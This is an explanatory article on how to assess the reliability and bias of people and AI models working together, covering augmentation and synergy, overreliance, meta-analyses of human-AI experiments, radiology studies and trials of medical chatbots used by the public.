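# Assessing the reliability and bias of people and AI working together as one system

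## What does it mean to assess a person and a model as one system?

A human-AI system consists of one or more people, one or more AI models, and the procedure they use to reach a joint answer or decision. A doctor who reads scans with software that marks suspicious areas works in such a system. So does a judge who sees a computed risk score before a bail hearing, or an office worker who edits a chatbot's draft. Developers usually test the AI model alone, by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting its right answers. But the answer that reaches the patient, the defendant or the customer often comes from the person and the model together. Researchers in computer science, economics, medicine and philosophy have therefore asked how reliable and how biased that joint answer is, and whether tests of the parts can predict it.

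Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, looks at a chest X-ray and an AI model's probabilities for several conditions. The radiologist then writes a diagnosis, and another doctor treats the patient accordingly. An evaluator could measure the model's predictions, the diagnosis the radiologist would have made without them, the diagnosis made with them, or what happened to the patient.

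In one experiment, scored two ways, a model's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much its advice helped. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients with and without a model's predictions. The model alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved diagnoses, while uncertain predictions made them worse. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, scored the same experiment as yes-or-no judgments on 15 findings instead of two broad ones, and found a mean accuracy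 of 90.09 percent without AI and 90.61 percent with it.

Studying patients' outcomes requires hospital records. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI tool that a large academic health system used daily to check scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. They linked 117,063 scans to the tool's output, the radiologist's diagnosis and the patient's later health. Radiologists agreed with the tool on 97 percent of the scans where it found no clot and on 84 percent of those where it flagged one. Mortality stayed roughly the same after the health system introduced the tool.

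Neither figure measures how accurately the scans were read. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the flagged clots in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have rejected fewer because they learned that the tool was usually right, or because they stopped checking. Mortality depends on treatment and a patient's other illnesses as well as the diagnosis, so the death rate could stay steady even if accuracy changed modestly.

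### Components, reliability and bias

A component is any single part of the system, such as the model, the person, the interface or a review step. The system also depends on the procedure that joins its components. In the hospital study, the tool moved every flagged scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and put a bright orange alert on it. If the hospital kept the same doctors and model but dropped the alert, it would have a different human-AI system. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call this procedure the protocol, which specifies how the person consults the AI and uses its output.

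Reliability is how often a process gives correct results on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. A single diagnosis has no success rate, but the process that produces diagnoses for many patients does. Ferrario and colleagues, who work within a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism, therefore attribute reliability to the repeated interaction between person and model. Because reliability also depends on the conditions, a rate measured for rested specialists reading clear images may not hold for trainees on a night shift.

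Bias has two senses, and it helps to say each time which one is meant. It can mean that errors lean in one direction, as when a radiologist reports many clots that are not there and misses few. It can also mean that error rates and outcomes differ between groups of people, as when a system misses more clots in women than in men. Averages easily hide differences between groups. If a system is right for 95 percent of patients in a group that makes up 80 percent of the total, and for 70 percent of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 90 percent.

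### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a human-AI system does well depends on the comparison. Write L_H for the loss of the person working alone, L_AI for the loss of the AI alone, and L_HAI for the loss of the two together. A loss is a number that grows with error; the simplest one is the share of cases answered wrongly. Two standards are in common use:

- Augmentation: L_HAI < L_H. The system does better than the person alone.
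- Synergy: L_HAI < min{L_H, L_AI}. The system does better than the person alone and better than the AI alone.

The terms come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Many papers call synergy "complementarity". A few use "synergy" to mean something else. For example, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses it for the gain that comes from the joint process itself and that neither partner's own contribution explains.

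Both standards are relative. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which the person has a loss of 0.75, the algorithm 0.5 and the combination 0.45. That is synergy, but if the loss were a share of wrong answers, the combination would still be wrong in 45 of every 100 cases. A hospital would want to know that error rate as well as how the combination compares with the person or the algorithm alone.

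A study needs all three losses to tell augmentation from synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55 percent accuracy, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. With photographs of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. People and AI together did better than either alone on the birds, but on the hotel reviews the AI did better without people. Comparing only people with and without AI would make the hotel task look more successful, because the gain there was 14 points, against 9 for the birds.

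Most studies don't measure how well the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI from 420 papers, and only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone. On average, the combinations showed augmentation but not synergy. Leaving out the AI's own score does not always matter. When legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation, augmentation is the natural standard. The same can be true when people catch rare but very serious errors that barely affect an average score.

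### A worked example with 100 cases

It may seem that the two solo scores would be enough to work out the joint one. They are not. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, for instance whether a scan shows a clot. The doctor gets 80 right and the model 90, and their answers overlap like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
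| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The doctor and the model give the same answer on 80 of the cases, and that answer is right 75 times and wrong 5 times. In each of the other 20 cases, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that shared answers stand and the doctor chooses between the two answers when they differ. The pair then scores anywhere from 75, which is worse than either alone, if the doctor always chooses wrongly, to 95 if the doctor always chooses correctly. A doctor who tosses a coin each time can expect to get 10 of the 20 right, for a score of 85. That is better than the doctor's 80 but worse than the model's 90, so it is augmentation without synergy.

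Even the range from 75 to 95 depends on more than the two solo scores. If the doctor still scores 80 and the model 90, but the model is right on every case the doctor gets right, the doctor can't correct any of the model's mistakes. The best possible joint score is then 90, and synergy is impossible. If the two never fail on the same case, the best possible score is 100. Components that tend to be wrong on the same cases have correlated errors, which limit what any procedure for combining their answers can achieve. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in one task, where the AI's mistakes coincided with people's more than in the other tasks and its help brought smaller gains.

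Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on becomes the final decision. Then synergy occurs if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the person rather than the AI. In the example, a doctor who never overrules the model scores exactly 90, and to score higher the doctor has to overrule it correctly more often than mistakenly.

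Their clinical data show that doctors and AI with similar accuracy separately can reach quite different accuracy together. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, the doctors' first answers were right 76 percent of the time, the AI's 80 percent and the final decisions 77 percent. In a study of spinal X-rays, the figures were 79, 78 and 88 percent. When the doctor was wrong at first and the AI right, the knee doctors ended up with the right answer in 46 of 284 readings, and the spine doctors in 38 of 47. When the doctor was right at first and the AI wrong, both groups kept the right answer about nine times in ten. The spine doctors therefore gained more mainly because they accepted correct advice more often. The studies differed in their doctors, images and AI (the knee AI was simulated), so the comparison does not show why the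 spine doctors did so.

In the spinal study, doctors also sometimes changed their answer when the AI had given the same one. In 10 readings they reached the right diagnosis after both they and the AI had been wrong, and in 16 they abandoned a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. A person talking with a chatbot has even more opportunity to reach an answer that neither had at the start. The limits of 75 and 95 apply only when the person chooses between two finished answers.

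### Overreliance and underreliance

Two kinds of error separate a real pair from the ideal 95. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct AI advice. The tendency to overrely is also called automation bias. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who underrelies by rejecting an accurate AI diagnosis.

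In the 100 cases, the pair can lose at most 5 correct answers to overreliance, the ones only the doctor had right, and at most 15 to underreliance, the ones only the model had right. If the pair loses o answers to overreliance and u to underreliance, its joint score is 95 − o − u. It achieves augmentation when o + u is below 15 and synergy when o + u is below 5.

| What the doctor does in a disagreement | Lost to overreliance | Lost to underreliance | Joint score |
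|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0 | 15 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin (expected) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 85 |
| Always takes the model's answer | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| Always picks the right answer | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The doctor who always gives way overrelies as much as possible, yet still outscores the coin-tosser by 5 points. A study that counted only overreliance would wrongly rank the coin-tosser higher. Comparing only the joint score with the person's own would show an improvement in both cases, but not how it came about. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also points out this limitation of such outcome measures.

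Real users fall well short of perfect selection between their own answer and the AI's. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed data from Bansal and colleagues on 1,621 people, some of whom worked alone while the others received advice from an AI, with explanations but no chance to ask questions. Those who received advice achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. The same share would raise the pair in the example from the doctor's own 80 to between 83 and 86, about the same as choosing between the two answers by coin toss.

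To count these errors, a researcher has to know what the person would have said without the AI. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a protocol with separate steps, so that people could answer before seeing the AI's advice. Hospitals rarely separate these steps. The radiologists in the embolism study made their diagnoses with the alert already on the screen, and nobody recorded what they would have concluded without it. Asking them for a first answer would provide this information, but it would also change the procedure, so the study would be testing a different system.

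### Two positions on what to test

Some researchers argue that the whole human-AI system should be assessed, because people act on its output and because the same components can give very different results under different procedures. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) takes this position and proposes that evaluators ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI, instead of the usual question of whether the AI can do the task in the person's place. Other papers propose different units of assessment. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) proposes testing an AI agent together with its environment, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) favours testing a model with its built-in tools.

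The opposing position is that evaluators should test the model alone, because they can do so once and reuse the results. Thousands of organisations may install the same model, each with its own staff and procedure, and nobody can run an experiment in all of them. A fixed set of questions is cheap and lets anyone compare models. Joint tests need ethics approval, recruitment and time, and their results may not apply elsewhere. In the embolism study, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the tool flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, so a joint score from one group of doctors could mislead another hospital. Testing a larger system can also make a score harder to interpret. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* concedes that a memory test no longer measures memory if the system can look up the answers on the internet.

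Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of the model alone, which they describe as fast, cheap and scalable, for basic screening. They would test with simulated users next and keep real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. Both sides accept that models need testing, but they differ over how much an evaluator can infer from a model's score about the answers people will reach with it. That depends on how people settle disagreements with a model. If they do so in a stable way, an evaluator could measure the habit once and calculate the joint score for each new model from that model's results and how far its errors overlap with people's. If the habit changes with the model, the interface and the user, the pair in the example could score anywhere from 75 to 95 even though the overlap of their errors is known, and only a test of the joint answers can narrow that range.

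## Do people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments that measure joint performance directly. On average, people do better with an AI than without one, but the two together do worse than whichever is stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues first found this pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Those papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, or measured differences in performance. Most of the AI systems were older predictive models, not generative ones such as chatbots.

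The experiments scored performance in different ways, from accuracy to the quality of a text. To compare their results, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

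The combinations scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64) but lower than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23). In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Malone called this loss "our most surprising finding". On average, an organisation would have done better using the stronger of the two alone, although it would have had to test both to know which was stronger. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the loss, since journals would be more likely to favour studies in which the combination succeeded.

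### The 2026 update

Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, their 2026 update on generative AI. The researchers set the search strategy and the criteria in advance. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts, and agents running on GPT-6 Astra read the full papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The search began with 1,759 records and grew to 15,495 as the agents followed citations to and from every accepted paper. Of these, 2,403 passed the first screening and 420 passed the full reading. These totals are from the October 26 run and will change, because the agents repeat the search on a schedule.

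At each stage, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves and had an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 check 30 more. The agent's judgments matched 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The mismatches on full papers occurred where the agent could not open the text. The researchers call their checks a sanity check and warn that models from different developers may make similar errors, which comparing their answers would not reveal.

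The new review hardly overlaps with the old one, yet its results are similar:

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly non-generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation: g (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy: g (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
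| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that people work less well with generative AI than with older systems. The two confidence intervals overlap, and the −0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the 8 experiments whose results differed most from the rest, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant, so a few extreme experiments do not account for all of it.

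The average gain over people alone may be overstated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. A standard estimate of the number of missing studies was zero, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not consider the matter settled. The two averages in the update also describe different sets of experiments. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included the AI alone, and researchers may include it mainly when an AI could plausibly do the task without help, so the average loss may not apply to the other comparisons.

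### Why the average does not predict a particular deployment

Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. I², which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between studies, was 97.7 percent for synergy in the first review and 93.8 percent in the second. The confidence intervals in the table are for the average result, so the result of the next experiment, or of a particular hospital's new system, could easily fall outside them.

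In the 2024 review, results differed most by whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

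An overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers choose, even if people's skill at using AI stays the same. Suppose every experiment had the average result for its group. If people were stronger in half of the experiments, the overall g would be −0.04. If people were stronger in 80 percent, it would be 0.26, and if the AI were stronger in 80 percent, it would be −0.34.

The same thing can happen in one workplace as its model improves. Suppose the doctor from the earlier example, who gets 80 of 100 cases right alone, now makes errors that are independent of the model's. Any answer they share still stands, and when they disagree, the doctor picks the right answer 70 percent of the time, however good the model is.

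| Model alone | Doctor and model together | Compared with the doctor alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 82.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| 80 | 86.4 | +6.4 | +6.4 |
| 90 | 90.2 | +10.2 | +0.2 |
| 95 | 92.1 | +12.1 | −2.9 |

The joint score rises with every improvement in the model, and so does the gain over the doctor alone. But synergy nearly disappears when the model reaches 90, and at 95 the pair gets 2.9 fewer answers right than the model alone. The two then disagree on 23 cases, and the model is right in 19 of them. On average, the doctor adds 2.8 correct answers by correcting the model and loses 5.7 by overruling it wrongly. To match the model, the doctor would have to settle 83 percent of the disagreements correctly.

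Both reviews found a similar pattern for augmentation, which was larger when the AI was the stronger of the two. In practice, the doctor's skill at settling disagreements may also change. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in their clinical data, in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less likely to correct its mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgment, notes that the 2024 averages mostly describe older systems. It concludes that when the AI is already stronger at a decision with a checkable answer, adding a person has repeatedly made the results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. As models improve, AI will be stronger at more of these decisions.

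Individual experiments can still show synergy. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people and a language model on deciding how much stock to order. People alone and the model alone each started from the recommendation of a conventional planning algorithm. When they worked together, people also saw the model's response to that recommendation. Averaged over three versions of the task, the joint score was 0.534, about 10 percent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alone. A company with a similar ordering problem would learn more from this experiment than from an average that includes tasks involving bird photographs and hotel reviews.

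The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 review, combinations did worse than the better partner on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better on creation tasks, such as writing text (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines people's ideas with routine filling-in that an AI does well. In the 2026 update, however, AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two performed about equally on creation tasks, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of which partner is stronger.

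Dividing the work between people and AI may also produce synergy. Only 3 experiments in the 2024 review gave them separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a clear result. In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). Augmentation was also larger when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002), and smaller among people recruited from online job platforms. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so some small p-values could have arisen by chance. They also examined each feature separately, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They treat these results as ideas for future experiments.

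### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

A person can only learn when to trust an AI by finding out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 review. They found that the typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, in which participants saw the AI's answers but never learned the correct ones. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not.

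The team, led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compared synergy in studies with and without feedback, then repeated the comparison using only studies in which the AI explained its answers. A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions.

| What participants received | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
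|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the loss when people received explanations but no feedback. Both positive estimates have intervals that extend well below zero, so the data do not establish that feedback produces synergy. There is stronger evidence that feedback makes a difference, but only in studies with explanations. In those studies the difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the data were 21 times as probable if feedback mattered as if it did not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was only 2.36 across all studies and 0.59, slightly favouring no effect, in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when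 people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

Since no experiment varied feedback, the comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in their tasks or participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one more feature from the original review, and the effects stayed in the same direction. A combination of features, or one that nobody recorded, could still explain the difference. The 10 studies with feedback also covered a narrow range of work. Their tasks included predicting whether defendants would reoffend, checking X-rayed baggage and sorting recyclable waste, but only one creation task, translating computer code.

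The effect of learning could also be larger than these figures suggest, because most studies reported one average for the whole session, including the early cases that people answered before they had learned anything. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow the answers case by case, participants moved towards a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals about its quality.

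The 2026 update's finding that explanations were associated with larger gains does not contradict the loss in this reanalysis, because the update's finding was about augmentation and the reanalysis measured synergy. An explanation could persuade a weak user to accept more correct advice, yet that user could still score below the AI. The update also covered generative AI, while the reanalysis covered mostly older systems.

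Feedback helps only if someone knows the correct answer and can supply it soon enough. A shop manager finds out within days whether an order was too large, but a radiologist may never learn whether an unclear shadow on a scan was a sign of disease. A chatbot could tailor explanations and comments to each user. But Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, warns in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and are not independent feedback.

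Working with AI can also make people worse at working alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about 10 minutes of AI help, people who lost access to the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. If an evaluator measures people's unaided performance just after they have used an AI, the scores may be lower than usual, which would exaggerate how much the AI helps. Most experiments are too short to show whether the decline lasts, and the 2026 meta-analysis cannot show how collaboration affects skills in the long run.

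### What a study can conclude without testing the AI alone

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that is informative even though it did not score the AI working alone. In one-day online workshops in 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one in commercial work. Experts then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how.

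| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |
| AI alone | Not tested |

The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the difference of 0.37 is good evidence of augmentation for individuals. One person with AI also did about as well as two people without it, so the tool could replace some of what a colleague contributes. The evidence for pairs is weaker. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

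These results don't show whether there was synergy, because the score for the AI alone is missing. If proposals from the AI alone had averaged 0.20 on this scale, one person with AI would have done better than either alone. If they had averaged 0.50, the person would have made the AI's work worse. The published results fit both cases. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the word "synergy" for pairs of people with AI, whose proposals reached the top tenth about 15 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for individuals without AI. But that comparison also leaves out the AI alone.

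The amount of AI text that participants kept gives only a hint of what they contributed themselves. Many kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so the AI alone might have scored nearly as well. But these participants may still have contributed their own knowledge by writing detailed instructions, rejecting earlier versions and checking the result. Some participants kept none of the AI's sentences and used it only to develop or test ideas.

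The experiment also measured separately how good people's ideas were and how well they chose among them. Everyone wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for people who had AI. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because their five ideas were better. The researchers suggest that AI users may have been worse judges of ideas they had not fully worked out themselves, or that the tool may have praised their first thoughts too readily, but they tested neither explanation. If choosing was the weak point, a company might do better to let individuals develop ideas with AI and have a pair of colleagues choose among them without it, though the experiment did not include this arrangement.

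Testing the AI alone would have needed no more participants, but the researchers would have had to decide what "alone" means, because someone has to write the instructions and choose which output to submit. In one fair version, the tool would get the same business problem and background material, produce five ideas, choose one and develop it, and the same experts would score the result. If an experienced employee wrote the instructions or chose the idea, the proposal would again be joint work. The score would also apply only to the model tested. A newer model could turn synergy into a loss, as in the doctor's case, even if it improved everyone's proposals.

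## Why do a model's test scores fail to predict how well its users do?

A test usually gives a model a complete description of a problem and records its answer. People who bring their own problems to a model have to decide what to tell it and how much of its reply to believe, and these decisions can reduce accuracy. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three language models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full description of a medical case, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time.

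The experiment ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a student's sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the right response. Each participant answered two scenarios as the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had separately listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

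The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

The control group did better at naming conditions. Their odds of success (the ratio of correct answers to incorrect ones) were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Overall, 43 percent of those choices were right, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

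| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models' scores did not predict which one would help people most. When tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Command R+ was the weakest at naming conditions when tested without users, but the best at mentioning them in conversation. Its users still listed the fewest relevant conditions on average, although the differences between the three groups of users were small.

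### How the correct answers disappeared

The second row of the table shows that much of the loss happened before the user had any advice to accept or reject. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

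The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Outside the sample of 30, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but the model may have been responding to a real difference between the messages, because only one user had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed.

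People then made little use of the correct suggestions they received. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were relevant. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have worked almost as well. When asked to explain their choices, some participants treated the model like a person who sounded sure of the answer. Others used it skilfully. One held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it, and another redirected the conversation after the model misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

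Leaving out information is also common outside experiments. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed HealthChat-11K, a collection of real health conversations with chatbots, and found that users may omit context without meaning to and often ask leading questions.

The gap between models and users could be larger or smaller in ordinary life than in the experiment. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who wrote down one. That could inflate the models' 94.9 percent, but it cannot explain why the control group beat the chatbot users under the same scoring. Participants also worked from a written description, which a real patient doesn't have. But a real patient can answer questions the description doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right than a £2.25 payment.

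### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a model is ready for use. To test this, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their user scenarios from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. They compared each model's exam score on a condition with its users' accuracy in the matching scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' accuracy in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases the model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

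An exam question leaves out most of what the participants found difficult. An expert has already selected the relevant facts and put them in medical terms, and the question ends with a short list of answers. A high score therefore shows that the model can connect the right facts with the right condition, but not whether a worried person will mention those facts.

Simulated patients did much better than real people, even though tests with them seem closer to the real task because the model has to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and let it consult the three models in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. Their results also varied far less than those of real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model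 and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

The simulations also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. When a scenario was 10 points easier for simulated patients, choosing care was on average only 2 to 3.3 points easier for people, depending on the model, rather than the 10 points that perfect prediction would give. Naming conditions was about equally hard or slightly harder for people in such a scenario. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But a developer who relied on these simulations would have expected nearly twice as many users to name a relevant condition as actually did.

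### Would newer models help?

The three models in the experiment were several generations old by the end of 2026. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would widen.

Recent tests of newer systems have mostly left users out. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 written cases to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They varied the circumstances of each case, collected 960 responses, and found that the system recommended too little care in 52 percent of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera objected that the test forced the system to choose a letter from A to D and stopped it from asking questions.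 They tested five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attributed such failures to the exam format. If they are right, a test without users can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. Their own experiment also had no human users, so it did not measure what people would do with the better answers.

A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, began in July 2026 with a planned enrollment of 220 people. Both groups use GPT-4o, but one group's version is instructed to ask about symptoms before it suggests anything, then list the possible conditions with their likelihoods and recommend a level of care, so the trial tests whether a better conversation helps when the model stays the same. A larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration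 in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. Participants answered before and after using one of the two, so the results could show how each person's answer changed.

### Turning a benchmark into conversations

Medical advice might be a special case, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested a simpler task. It took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and asked people to answer them with a chatbot's help. Participants could see the full question and all the options, and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer.

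The main study had 650 participants, who each used either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Everyone answered a few questions alone. For the rest, half had to try each question before consulting the chatbot, and the others could consult it immediately. The published dataset, which includes two earlier pilots, contains 7,336 conversations, along with answers from people alone and from the models alone.

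Evaluators normally score a model on MMLU by making it reply with a single letter. Scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the difference therefore came from an unrealistic test format, and evaluators could remove that half without recruiting human participants.

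The gap in accuracy between the two models shrank when people used them. When the models answered freely and without a user, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. The gap was 9 points among people who consulted the chatbot immediately and 5 points among those who tried the question first. A company could therefore pay more for a model that makes its staff only slightly more accurate.

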